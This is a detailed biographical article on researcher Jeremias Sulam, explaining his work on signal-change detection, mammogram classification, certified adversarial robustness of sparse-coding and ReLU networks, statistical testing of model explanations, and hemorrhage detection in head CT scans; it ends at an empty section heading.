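# Jeremias Sulam: career and research from Argentina and the Technion to Johns Hopkins

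## Education, academic posts and awards

Jeremias Sulam is an Argentine engineer and computer scientist who works on the mathematics of machine learning and on medical imaging. He has been an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore since January 2026. He studied bioengineering in Argentina and earned his doctorate in computer science at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. Sources disagree about his title because the promotion is recent. Sulam's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), which he updated in February 2026, gives "associate professor", while his homepage and several older university pages give "assistant professor".

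### Bioengineering in Entre Ríos, 2007 to 2013

Sulam entered the Universidad Nacional de Entre Ríos (UNER), a public university in north-eastern Argentina, in February 2007 and graduated summa cum laude in March 2013. UNER had created its bioengineering degree in 1985. The engineering faculty that teaches it was small, with 868 students in 2012, according to *Resolución Nº 301* (2014), a ruling by CONEAU, Argentina's university accreditation commission.

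He published his first research there as an undergraduate. In 2011 he presented a paper on estimating heart rate with a webcam to the student section of a workshop on information processing and control in Oro Verde, Entre Ríos, and won the prize for best student paper. The technique, photoplethysmography, works because each heartbeat changes the volume of blood in the vessels under the skin, and therefore how much light the skin reflects. A camera pointed at a face records these faint changes in brightness, and their rhythm gives the pulse without electrodes or gel. In 2012 he won a second student award, at a meeting of young researchers in Curitiba, Brazil, for a paper that applied nonlinear time series analysis to healthy and pathological voices.

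The most developed work of these years concerns signals whose source changes slightly without any obvious change in the signal itself. Cases such as brain recordings at the start of an epileptic seizure motivated it. In *Nonlinear slight parameter changes detection*, Sulam, Schlotthauer and Torres (2012) proposed a new approach, which was to learn how the signal behaves while nothing is changing, predict it one sample ahead, and treat bad predictions as a sign of change. Gastón Schlotthauer and María E. Torres worked at UNER's laboratory for signals and nonlinear dynamics, and Torres had already published wavelet and entropy methods for the same problem.

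The method starts from a template, a stretch of signal during which the source presumably stays the same. It describes each moment by a short list of samples spaced a fixed delay τ apart, for example x(n − 2τ), x(n − τ) and x(n). With enough samples in each list, the lists, plotted as points, trace a shape that closely matches the path of the hidden system. To forecast the next value, the algorithm finds all moments in the template whose lists lie within a radius ε of the current one and averages the values that came next. Two quantities can then indicate a change. The prediction error is the gap between the forecast and the true sample. The prediction failure is 1 when the template contains no neighbour within the radius and 0 otherwise. A cumulative sum test is applied to the prediction error and reports a detection once the evidence for a shift in the average error passes a threshold.

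Sulam and colleagues tried this on three chaotic systems, which follow exact rules yet produce irregular output. In the Hénon map, a pair of short equations, they lowered one parameter from 1.40 to 1.32 at sample 2001, and the test detected a change at sample 2011. In the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, they lowered a parameter from 8/3 to 1.5 around sample 8000, and the test detected the change at sample 8072. The third system simulates the brain's electrical activity. Its parameter changed gradually, reaching the middle of the drift at sample 6000, and the test detected the change at sample 6110.

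These detections of small changes are quick, but the evidence is thin. All three signals came from equations rather than from patients, and the paper has one run per system and no count of false alarms. The user also has to choose the threshold and the radius. The Hénon map test used a radius 0.3 times that of the other two tests. The paper leaves finding the best radius and testing on real biological signals to later work.

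In 2013 the National Academy of Engineering gave Sulam its annual prize for the best engineering graduates of Argentine universities. The Academy created the prize in 1993, according to La Voz de San Justo's report on a later winner, *Graduado de la UTN San Francisco fue premiado por la Academia Nacional*. Universities propose candidates, and the Academy chooses the winners for their ability and dedication over the whole degree, according to cet's article on a winner from Tucumán, *Premio a los Mejores Egresados de Carreras de Ingeniería de Universidades Argentinas* (2010).

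### The Technion and IBM, 2013 to 2018

Sulam began his doctorate in the Technion's computer science department in August 2013 under Michael Elad, who works on sparse modelling of signals and images. In his thesis, he studied how to extend sparse models from small image patches to whole images. According to the Technion's *Jeremias Sulam (Ph.D. Thesis Seminar)* (2017), he presented it on 8 November 2017. He submitted it the same month and received the degree in March 2018. In the acknowledgements of *From Local to Global Sparse Modeling*, Sulam (2018) thanked his friends at the UNER signals laboratory for guiding his "first academic and research steps". He also won two smaller prizes as a student, second place at the department's poster day in 2014 and best student poster at a 2017 summer school in Italy on signal processing and deep learning.

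He spent the summer of 2016 as an intern in the medical imaging group of IBM Research in Haifa, where he helped organise the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge and worked on a classifier for mammograms. Most systems at the time needed a radiologist to outline each tumour in the training images, which is slow and expensive. In *Maximizing AUC with Deep Learning for Classification of Imbalanced Mammogram Datasets*, Sulam, Ben-Ari and Kisilev (2017) instead trained a network using a single yes-or-no label per image.

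That creates two difficulties, the first of which is size. A mammogram measures roughly 1,000 by 3,000 pixels, and a malignant finding can be a few tens of pixels wide. Standard image networks expect an input of about 224 by 224 pixels, and shrinking a 3,000-pixel image to that size would reduce a 30-pixel lesion to about two pixels. The researchers therefore kept the image at full resolution. They ran an existing network over a 15-by-15 grid of overlapping windows, which produced 4,096 numbers per window, and trained a second network to turn that grid into one score for the image.

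The other difficulty is that healthy images far outnumber suspicious ones. In the larger of their two datasets, 1,869 images were negative and 164 positive, so a program that called every image healthy would be right 92% of the time and find no cancer. The authors therefore trained for the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative image in which the positive image gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

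A network cannot learn directly from a count of correctly ordered pairs, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. The method replaces the count with a smooth penalty, log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺)), where s⁺ is the score of the positive image and s⁻ that of the negative one. The penalty is close to zero when the positive image scores far higher, and it grows steadily as the positive image's score drops relative to the negative one's. Comparing each image with all those of the opposite class takes little memory, because the program stores only the earlier scores, which are single numbers, and not the images.

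| Method | AUC, proprietary dataset (796 patients) | AUC, INbreast (115 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Image shrunk to 224 × 224, existing network | 0.677 | 0.602 |
| Full-resolution design, ordinary training loss | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| Full-resolution design, AUC loss | 0.767 | 0.650 |

The ordering is the same in both datasets, which supports the approach. The full-resolution design contributed slightly more of the gain than the new loss. The figures are averages over five splits of the data, reported without error ranges. Even the larger dataset has only 80 positive patients, so a gain as small as the 0.020 that the loss added on INbreast could be chance. The positive labels were also based on radiologists' ratings of how suspicious an image looked. Sulam and colleagues compared their 0.650 with the 0.76 that an earlier system reached on INbreast using outlined tumours, and concluded that the task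 is much harder without local annotations.

IBM also applied for a patent naming the same three people. The United States granted it in May 2020 as Ben-Ari, Kisilev and Sulam (2020), *Classifying Medical Images Using Deep Convolution Neural Network (CNN) Architecture*. After his doctorate, Sulam stayed at the Technion for part of 2018 as a postdoctoral fellow in the same department, and he had left Israel by the time the patent was granted.

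### Johns Hopkins, from 2018

In March 2017, while a doctoral student, Sulam gave a seminar on his dictionary learning research at the Johns Hopkins Center for Imaging Science. He joined the university's Department of Biomedical Engineering as an assistant professor in October 2018 and held that rank for a little over seven years. In January 2020, he received secondary appointments in computer science and in applied mathematics and statistics. He also belongs to the Center for Imaging Science, the Mathematical Institute for Data Science (MINDS), and the university's institutes for neuroscience and for data science and AI.

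His first awards as a faculty member included the best paper award at a 2021 workshop on interpretable machine learning in healthcare, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning, for a paper on explaining the output of image classifiers. In 2022 the Karen Toffler Charitable Trust made him a Toffler Scholar, with $30,000 for work on a form of magnetic resonance imaging. He was also a finalist that year for the engineering school's teaching and mentoring awards.

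The largest award came in 2023 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds basic research, through its CAREER programme for early-career faculty. Sulam puts the grant at $572,922, all of it for his own group, from July 2023 to June 2028. Its title is *Interpretable and Robust Machine Learning Models: Analysis and Algorithms*, and much of his work at Hopkins has been on interpretability and robustness. A predictor is any program that turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis. It is robust if small changes to the input do not cause errors, even when an adversary picks the changes. It is interpretable if a person can find out which parts or properties of the input its output depends on.

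In 2024 he won a Catalyst Award, an internal Johns Hopkins grant worth $75,000 over one year. OneNeuro (2024), the university's neuroscience initiative, listed him among six researchers from its community who received one that year. His project was titled *Understanding Large Language Models, one hypothesis at a time*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were a new subject for him, as his earlier work had mostly concerned images and signals.

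The university then appointed him William R. Brody Faculty Scholar from July 2025 to June 2030. Robert Seder and Deborah L. Harmon established the award in 2008 for promising young faculty in biomedical engineering, according to the Kavli Neuroscience Discovery Institute's *Jeremias Sulam Named William R. Brody Faculty Scholar in Biomedical Engineering*. He was an assistant professor when he was appointed and became an associate professor six months into the term.

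### Sparse representation: a signal made of few pieces

On his faculty profile Sulam describes his interest as the information that signals contain, how to represent it, and how to use it to make decisions. The representation he has worked with since the Technion is the sparse one. Papyan, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations*, a review that Sulam co-wrote, define it as the description of data as a linear combination of a few atoms from a dictionary. In symbols,

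x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

Here x is the signal, written as a column of numbers. D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are atoms, which are basic patterns of the same length as the signal. The column z contains one number for each atom, which sets how much of that atom goes into the mixture.

A toy case shows how this works. Take signals of four samples and a dictionary of ten atoms. The first four atoms are single spikes, from d₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) to d₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1). The other six are broader patterns:

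- d₅ = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- d₆ = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- d₇ = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- d₈ = (1, −1, −1, 1)
- d₉ = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- d₁₀ = (0, 0, 1, 1)

The signal x = (3, 5, 3, 3) is a flat level of 3 with a bump of 2 at the second sample, so x = 3d₅ + 2d₂. Its representation is z = (0, 2, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with two nonzero entries out of ten.

Infinitely many other choices of z give exactly the same signal, because ten unknowns have to satisfy only four equations. For example, the four spikes alone produce it with coefficients 3, 5, 3 and 3, and so does 3d₉ + 3d₁₀ + 2d₂. The first answer uses the fewest atoms, and no other pair from this dictionary produces x. It is also the most informative description, because it separates the level from the bump.

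The sign ≈ allows for noise. If an instrument recorded (3.1, 4.9, 3, 3), an exact match would need more atoms, but the same z would still fit every sample to within 0.1, and the difference would count as error in the model.

Two computational problems follow from the formula. Dictionary learning is the task of finding a D in which a large set of example signals all have sparse representations. Pursuit is the task of finding the sparse z for a given signal when D is known. With ten atoms, a computer can try all 45 pairs. With 1,000 atoms and ten nonzero entries, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, so practical pursuit algorithms take shortcuts, which do not always find the right atoms.

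## Research at Johns Hopkins on robust predictors and tested explanations

At Johns Hopkins, Sulam began to use sparse representations, also called sparse codes, to classify signals as well as to describe them. He worked on a known weakness of image classifiers. An attacker can often find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for the eye to notice that makes the classifier give a wrong label. Researchers kept finding ways to break the defences that engineers proposed. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the label of a given input. In later work, Sulam sought a guaranteed limit on how often an explanation of a prediction is wrong.

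### A classifier built on sparse codes

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved a certificate for a classifier with two stages. The first is a pursuit, which turns the input x into the code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises a poor fit to the signal. The right-hand term is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and it pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero. A linear classifier then scores each class by a weighted sum of the code's entries and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the dictionary and the classifier's weights together.

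Suppose the atoms are three single spikes, so that D is the identity matrix, and λ is 1. The pursuit then sets entries of x with magnitude below 1 to zero and moves the others towards zero by 1. The input x = (3, 0.2, 0.1) has the code (2, 0, 0). If an adversary raises the second entry to 0.7, the code is still (2, 0, 0), so every score stays the same. In contrast, the score of a linear classifier applied directly to x with weights (1, 5, 5) rises from 4.5 to 7.

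The encoder gap, which Mehta and Gray proposed in 2013 for data without an adversary, measures the size of this buffer. Each atom dᵢ has a value λ − |⟨dᵢ, x − Dz⟩|, where x − Dz is the part of the signal that the code leaves out. This value is zero for atoms in use and larger for atoms that are further from entering the code. In the example, the three values are 0, 0.8 and 0.9. The gap τₛ is the (s + 1)-th smallest value, where s is the number of atoms allowed into the code, so τ₁ is 0.8.

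The theorem guarantees the label against every perturbation of length ν or less, provided that

ν ≤ min{ τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c }.

The margin ρ is the lead of the winning class over the runner-up, and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The constant ηₛ is zero when the atoms are perpendicular and grows as they overlap. The unused atoms stay unused if the perturbation is at most half the gap. The coefficients of the other atoms can still change, but the code as a whole moves by at most ν/√(1 − ηₛ), and the second limit keeps this movement too small to eliminate the margin.

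Suppose one class has weights (1, 5, 5) and a rival class has weights of zero. The margin is then 2, c is about 7.14, and the theorem certifies perturbations up to length 0.28. This certificate is sound but can be far too conservative. It does not cover the harmless move from 0.2 to 0.7, whose length of 0.5 exceeds even the limit of 0.4 from the gap. In fact, no perturbation shorter than about 1.47 changes the label, while a perturbation of only 0.63 can change the label given by the linear classifier on x.

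Earlier guarantees, including one that Sulam co-wrote, assumed that a sparse model had generated the data, an assumption that is hard to check for photographs. The gap can be computed from the data. The constant ηₛ is generally too hard to compute exactly, but the correlations between atoms give an upper bound on it.

Sulam and colleagues first attacked a classifier of synthetic signals, with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions, and found that no perturbation below the certified size changed a label. They then trained models with 256 atoms on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted how many of 200 test images were both correctly classified and certified. The results were comparable to those of randomized smoothing, the popular alternative at the time, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Smoothing works for any classifier, but it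 needs many samples, has a small chance of failure and requires a new smoothed model for each noise level. The sparse certificate is deterministic and takes little computation, but it applies only to this kind of model. It also cannot certify perturbations longer than λ/2, which was 0.10 and 0.15 for the two MNIST models, with λ at 0.2 and 0.3. Raising λ raises this limit but makes the codes cruder, which lowers accuracy.

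The researchers also bounded how much a model's error under attack can differ between its training data and new data. With d input dimensions, p atoms and m training examples, the bound grows roughly as √((d + 1)p/m). The adversary's strength affects only a smaller term that shrinks as 1/m, so robustness adds little to the amount of data needed. The bound describes these trends but is too loose to be informative about a particular MNIST model, because with 784 pixels, 256 atoms and 60,000 images the square root is 1.8, above the largest possible error rate of 1.

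### Extending the argument to neural networks

Few practical systems run a pursuit, so the next question was whether ordinary neural networks have a similar buffer. Many use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero whenever the weighted sum entering a neuron is negative. A neuron with a clearly negative sum behaves like an unused atom. For example, if its sum is −2 and its weight vector has length 5, the input to that layer must move by at least 0.4 before the neuron switches on.

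Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) built a certificate on this fact in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, which appeared in a journal in 2023. A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The usual estimate for a network multiplies the layers' constants together and has to hold for every possible input. Near a particular input, however, deleting the neurons that are certain to stay off leaves a smaller network with exactly the same outputs. The smaller network's constant is never larger than the full network's and is often smaller.

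The user can choose how many neurons to treat as off. Treating more as off lowers the constant but shrinks the neighbourhood in which the simplification holds, because some of the added neurons are close to switching on. A search over perturbation sizes finds the best compromise for each input. In a trained MNIST network, at most half the neurons in each layer were active on any test image, and Muthukumar and Sulam report constants two to three times smaller than the global one in typical settings. They also show that the 2020 certificate for sparse coding is a special case of the new one.

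Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, applied the idea to why large networks work on data they have not seen. Classical theory often fails to explain this, because its upper limit on the error can exceed 100% for networks with more parameters than training examples. The paper shows when inactive neurons stay inactive under small changes to the weights. The resulting limit depends on the part of the network that is active on each input, which need not grow in proportion to the network's width. On MNIST, the limit fell below 100% in some settings, with a reference distribution over networks chosen using data. The result is modest in absolute terms, but many earlier limits were uninformative for such networks.

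Sulam continued the work on robustness with Ambar Pal and René Vidal. His curriculum vitae lists a 2023 paper on the role of data concentration in robustness and a 2024 paper on certifying robustness to perturbations that change only a few entries of the input.

### Importance scores and their missing error rates

A certificate shows that a label is stable, but it does not show what the label depends on. Many explanation methods score each input feature to show this, often using the Shapley value from game theory, which treats the features as players and the prediction as their joint winnings. A feature's value is the average amount by which the prediction rises when the feature joins a group of others, over all possible groups. Features outside the group receive random values drawn from the data, conditional on the values of those inside it.

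*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022), which Sulam co-wrote, illustrates the difficulty with a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. Reporting only weight probably leaves something out, and reporting all four tells a doctor little. The values don't indicate which cutoff to use or how often a given cutoff would flag a feature that does not matter.

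Statisticians usually define importance through conditional independence. A feature is unimportant if, for someone who already knows the other features, it adds no information about the outcome. SHAP-XRT applies this to a single prediction. For a feature j and a group C of other features, the null hypothesis is

f(X̃ with C and j fixed) has the same distribution as f(X̃ with C fixed),

where f is the model and X̃ is the patient's record with random values in all the entries that are not fixed. The test draws a prediction with j fixed and K predictions without it. The p-value is the share of all K + 1 predictions that are at least as high as the one with j fixed, counting that one itself. Under the null hypothesis, a p-value of α or less occurs with probability at most α.

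The main theorem links the two approaches. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and a large K, the expected p-value of the test for one group is at most 1 minus the feature's average contribution to that group. For the hypothesis that j matters to no group, the limit is 2(1 − φ), where φ is the Shapley value. To guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05 or less, φ must therefore be at least 0.975. The patient's weight, with a Shapley value of 0.35, gives a limit of 1.3, which is uninformative because a p-value can't exceed 1. A very large Shapley value therefore supports a statistical claim, but values of the usual size do not, so the test itself has to be run. Teneggi and colleagues present the result as a way to understand Shapley values, not to replace them. The number of groups also doubles with every added feature, so testing them all soon becomes impossible.

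### Testing concepts by betting

A score for each pixel is of limited use, even with an error rate, because people want to know whether colour or shape mattered. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, therefore tested semantic concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "striped". They used vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into vectors of the same kind. The classifier works on the image's vector h. The text "striped" gives a concept vector c, and they took the suitably scaled inner product of c and h as the amount of that concept in the image.

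With Ŷ for the model's score for a class and Zⱼ for the amount of concept j, the paper has three null hypotheses:

- **Global:** Ŷ is independent of Zⱼ across the population of images.
- **Global conditional:** Ŷ is independent of Zⱼ given the amounts of all the other concepts on the list.
- **Local conditional:** for one image and a set S of its concepts, also fixing concept j at its observed amount leaves the distribution of the score unchanged.

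Because dogs often carry sticks, the score for "dog" may depend on "stick" across all images but be independent of it given "tail" and "paws". In that case, the global hypothesis is false and the conditional one is true.

The test is a game in which a bettor wagers against the null hypothesis. The bettor's wealth starts at 1. In round t the bettor stakes a fraction vₜ of it, new data produce a payoff κₜ, and wealth is multiplied by 1 + vₜκₜ. Stake and payoff both lie between −1 and 1. The test rejects the null hypothesis once wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If every round had a stake of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.6, wealth would be multiplied by 1.3 each time. It would be 17.9 after round 11 and 23.3 after round 12, when the test would reject.

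The payoffs are designed to average zero if the null hypothesis is true, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In that case, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the tester's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check after every round and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Checking an ordinary p-value this way would produce too many false alarms.

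Each round of the global test swaps the concept amounts of two images, which breaks any link between concept and score. A function fitted to earlier rounds rates how strongly each pair of concept amount and score appears linked, and the payoff is positive if the real pairs rate higher than the swapped ones. If there is no link, swapping makes no difference on average. The global conditional test replaces the concept's amount with a random one drawn to fit the other concepts. The local test compares scores for random image vectors drawn with and without concept j fixed.

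Wealth grows faster when the dependence is stronger, so the concepts can also be ranked by the number of rounds before rejection. Testing many concepts at once produces more false alarms, so the procedure raises the threshold. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first rejection requires wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the reported concepts at or below 5%.

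### Results on synthetic and real images

Teneggi and Sulam first ran their tests on data whose true dependences they knew. In one experiment, a network learned to count coloured digits in 50,000 synthetic images, in which the number of red threes depended on the number of green fives but not of blue twos. The global test kept false alarms within the 5% limit. The conditional test worked with one common way of comparing distributions, but with a simpler one it almost never rejected the null hypothesis. With only 100 samples, it also ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives.

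They then tested eight vision-language models on three collections of photographs. The first, Animals with Attributes 2, has 37,322 images of 50 species. For each of ten species, they tested 20 attributes, ten common in the species and ten absent from it. They compared their method with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which trains a simple linear classifier on the concept amounts and uses its weights to measure importance.

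| Method | Classifier accuracy | Agreement of rankings between models | F1 score against annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test, global | 99.50% | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 0.65 ± 0.11 |
| Betting test, global conditional | 99.50% | 0.46 ± 0.17 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
| Concept bottleneck | 95.11% | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.53 ± 0.14 |

The accuracy column shows a real advantage for the betting test, because it examines the original classifier, while the bottleneck replaces it with a weaker one. The F1 scores are less impressive, because each method named ten of the 20 attributes as important, and a random choice of ten would score about 0.5. The standard used for scoring is also imperfect, because a model can use an attribute's absence as evidence.

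The second collection holds 11,788 photographs of birds. The researchers drew a small random sample from the ten classes that the models recognised best. On this sample, the local test reached an F1 score of 0.93 when it fixed one or two other concepts, and 0.88 when it fixed four. This task was easier because the test used human annotations of each photograph instead of the model's own concept amounts, and because the concepts that were present had been chosen as typical of the species. The third collection, Imagenette, has no annotations to check against. On it, the local test's rankings for different models had an agreement of 0.59, on a scale from −1 to 1.

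### Objections and later work

One objection is that the answer depends on the list of concepts. Adding "tail" to the list can make "stick" unimportant in the conditional test, although the classifier has not changed. Teneggi and Sulam see the freedom to choose concepts as an advantage, since a doctor, a patient and a regulator may each want an explanation in different terms. They concede that a chosen concept may be poorly represented in the model or uninformative for the task. A result for "stick" concerns a number computed from that word, which may not reliably indicate the presence of a stick.

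The conditional and local tests also need a sampler, a program that draws realistic values for some quantities given others. The 5% guarantee assumes that the sampler is accurate. The researchers knew the exact distributions in the synthetic experiments but had to estimate them for the photographs, so the error rate there is only as reliable as the estimate. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest modern generative models as better samplers. The global test doesn't need a sampler because it only swaps observed values.

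A deeper objection is that dependence does not establish a mechanism. The score and the concept amount are both computed from the same image vector, so they can vary together even if the classifier does not use the concept. The conditional test rules out explanations that involve the other listed concepts, but not those that involve anything unlisted. Strictly read, the paper claims only dependence, but readers may take the word "important" to mean something stronger, which the tests do not support.

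*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes an independent case for testing explanations statistically. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reviews evidence that popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In a small demonstration with 300 film reviews, a random language model appeared to contain information about whether each review was positive. The paper proposes reporting uncertainty and testing each finding against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights.

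This supports Sulam's insistence on error rates, and the betting test corrects for testing many concepts, which addresses the salmon study's original mistake. But the null hypotheses are different. The output of a random network can depend on how striped an image is, and a betting test that reported this would be correct. Ruling out such findings requires a comparison with a random network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, even this comparison is a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well.

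In 2025 Bharti, Yi and Sulam published *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. Researchers in this field usually call features sufficient if they alone preserve a prediction, and necessary if removing them changes it. The same year Wang, Popel and Sulam published *CBM-zero*, on concept bottleneck models without the kind of performance loss seen in the animal experiment. As of February 2026, Sulam listed a submitted paper with Bharti and Pal, *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, which applies sequential testing to auditing several data streams.

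## The research group, its medical projects and his public statements

Sulam's research group applies its work on robustness, explanations and error rates mainly to medical and biological data. His students come from departments including computer science and neuroscience, and more than half have had a second adviser.

### Students and funding

Sulam listed nine current and former doctoral students in February 2026.

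| Student | Field and years | Research | Co-adviser | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambar Pal | Computer science, 2018–2024 | Robustness and the geometry of data | René Vidal | Amazon |
| Jeff Ruffolo | Molecular biophysics, 2019–2023 | Antibody structure and design | Jeff Gray | Profluent |
| Ramchandran Muthukumar | Computer science, 2019–2025 | Robust and parsimonious models | – | Postdoc, University of Chicago |
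| Tiger Xu | Neuroscience, from 2021 | Image analysis of brain cells | Dwight Bergles | – |
| Beepul Bharti | Biomedical engineering, from 2021 | Fair and interpretable models | – | – |
| Zhenzhen Wang | Biomedical engineering, from 2021 | Computational pathology | Aleksander Popel | – |
| Zhenghan Fang | Biomedical engineering, from 2021 | Reconstruction of brain images | – | – |
| Jacopo Teneggi | Computer science, from 2022 | Interpretability | – | – |
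| Emeline Haroldsen | Chemical and biomolecular engineering, from 2024 | Protein docking | Jeff Gray | – |

Muthukumar, who defended his thesis in July 2025, is the most recent confirmed graduate. Xu was scheduled to defend on 26 September 2025 but still appears as a student on the February 2026 list.

Most of the co-advisers work on biological problems, including in their joint projects with Sulam. In 2023, Xu, Bergles, Sulam and others published a method in *Nature Methods* that sharpens microscope images so that researchers can follow changes in synapses in living mice. Wang and Popel worked with Sulam on patterns of cells around breast tumours that may help predict a patient's outcome. Teneggi, who came to Baltimore from the Politecnico di Torino, has worked on explanations and error guarantees, and was an intern in the summer of 2023 at Profluent, the protein design company that Ruffolo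 joined. Nicolás Varela-Long, a student at Sulam's old university, UNER, visited the group from August to December 2024 to work on explanations for medical imaging.

Sulam puts the group's funding since 2018 at more than $4.4 million, and says he has contributed to collaborative projects worth over $17.9 million. The figures differ because his share of a large project is often small. For example, his group received 8% of a $1 million project on adversarial attacks from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The group's largest share of a grant was 81% of $888,750 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study demographic bias in radiology. Canon Medical Systems paid $368,000 for work on removing noise from CT scans, half of it to Sulam's group. The $75,000 Catalyst project on large language models ran until June 2025.

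### Finding bleeding in head CT scans

A head CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images, about 35 on average in the collection the group used. Bleeding inside the skull can be fatal and may show in only a few of the images. To train a detector, a hospital could ask radiologists to label every image, or it could collect one yes-or-no label per examination. Collecting one label per examination takes much less work, and software can sometimes extract the label from the radiologist's written report. However, a single label doesn't show where the bleeding is, and the model might learn to recognise something that often accompanies bleeding, such as a swelling outside the skull.

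*Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required* (Teneggi, Yi and Sulam, 2022) compared the two kinds of label. Paul Yi is a radiologist who at the time directed an imaging centre at the University of Maryland. The team used 21,784 examinations from a public Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) collection, in which experts had labelled all 752,803 images. They kept 20% of the examinations for validation.

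Both models use the same network f to turn each image into 256 numbers, and the same kind of final classifier g to turn 256 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The image-trained model scores each image separately, and the highest score becomes the score of the examination. The examination-trained model combines the images before it classifies them:

H(X) = g(a₁f(x₁) + a₂f(x₂) + … + aᵣf(xᵣ)).

Here x₁ to xᵣ are the r images, and the attention weights a₁ to aᵣ are non-negative and add up to 1. The model computes the weights from the images. Training favors weights that emphasize images that help predict the label, so the model can learn which images matter without labels for individual images. The two designs are identical for a scan with only one image, so the comparison is mostly between labels rather than network designs.

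The researchers also tested both models on two outside collections, CQ500 and CT-ICH. The table gives the AUC, the same measure Sulam used for the mammograms.

| Test data | Examinations | Trained on image labels | Trained on examination labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA validation set | 4,348 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.636 |
| CQ500 | 436 | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.147 |
| CT-ICH | 75 | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.032 |

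The RSNA result is the strongest evidence that examination labels suffice, because the dataset is large and the scores are almost equal. Teneggi and colleagues read the CT-ICH result as a sign that the examination-trained model works better on new patients. That conclusion is much less secure, because CT-ICH has 36 positive examinations and a p-value of 0.032 would not pass a standard correction for three comparisons.

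The image-trained model learned from 601,930 labels and the other from 17,388, about 35 times fewer. This ratio is the average number of images in a scan. Labelling a scan is faster than labelling every image in it, but not necessarily 35 times faster, because a radiologist still has to look through the scan. The researchers also needed about 35,000 image labels, from 1,000 examinations, to check that the models found the right images. If those labels are counted for both models, the difference falls to about twelvefold.

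Examination labels work well only in large numbers. The image-trained model was better at identifying images that show bleeding when there were fewer than about 10,000 labels of either kind, but the examination-trained model overtook it with more. Comparing equal numbers of labels gives examination labels an advantage in images, since 10,000 of them come with roughly 350,000 images. But it is the relevant comparison for a hospital that has many scans but little radiologist time.

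### How explanations located the bleeding

A radiologist who receives an alert needs to know which images to check. The examination-trained model can be used to select them in two ways. One is to take every image whose attention weight is at least 1/r, the weight each of the scan's r images would have if all counted equally (0.025 for 40 images). The other is to apply the same cutoff to each image's Shapley value, its average contribution to the examination's score. Both methods found positive images about as well as the image-trained model did. All the models performed worse when the bleeding appeared in only a few consecutive images.

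The researchers used two explanation methods to locate the bleeding within an image. Grad-CAM, which is popular in radiology, highlights the regions to which the score is most sensitive. The other, h-Shap, came from an earlier paper by Teneggi, Luster and Sulam. It calculates Shapley values for a few large parts of the image, discards the parts that contribute little, and divides the rest into smaller parts. This avoids most of the usual computation. The resulting Shapley values are exact if an image is positive whenever at least one part of it would be positive alone, an assumption that suits bleeding well.

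Teneggi and colleagues compared the highlighted regions with radiologists' annotations on 1,162 images from CQ500 and 130 from CT-ICH. No combination of model and explanation method was best for every type of bleeding. In their examples, the highlights gather around the bleeding and not around associated injuries. The comparison covers only images that both models had correctly flagged, so it excludes the bleeding they missed. Grad-CAM also calls for caution because it relies on gradients. In 2024 Sulam, Yi and others published a paper on bone and joint X-rays titled "Gradient-based saliency maps are not trustworthy visual explanations of automated AI musculoskeletal diagnoses".

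The work won an RSNA trainee prize in 2022. Microsoft Research's *Should expert radiologists label individual images or entire examinations?* describes how Teneggi used the company's open-source medical imaging software and cloud computers to train the models. The journal version, *Examination-Level Supervision for Deep Learning–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Head CT Scans*, appeared in December 2023. RSNA's summary of the model lists detection and triage among its intended uses and excludes diagnosis. The study used existing public data, so it doesn't show whether the model would help in a working hospital. *Precise Image-level CT Localization of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), in the same journal, describes a different network with the same goal and an added stage of fine-tuning on local data.

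### Error limits for reconstructed scans

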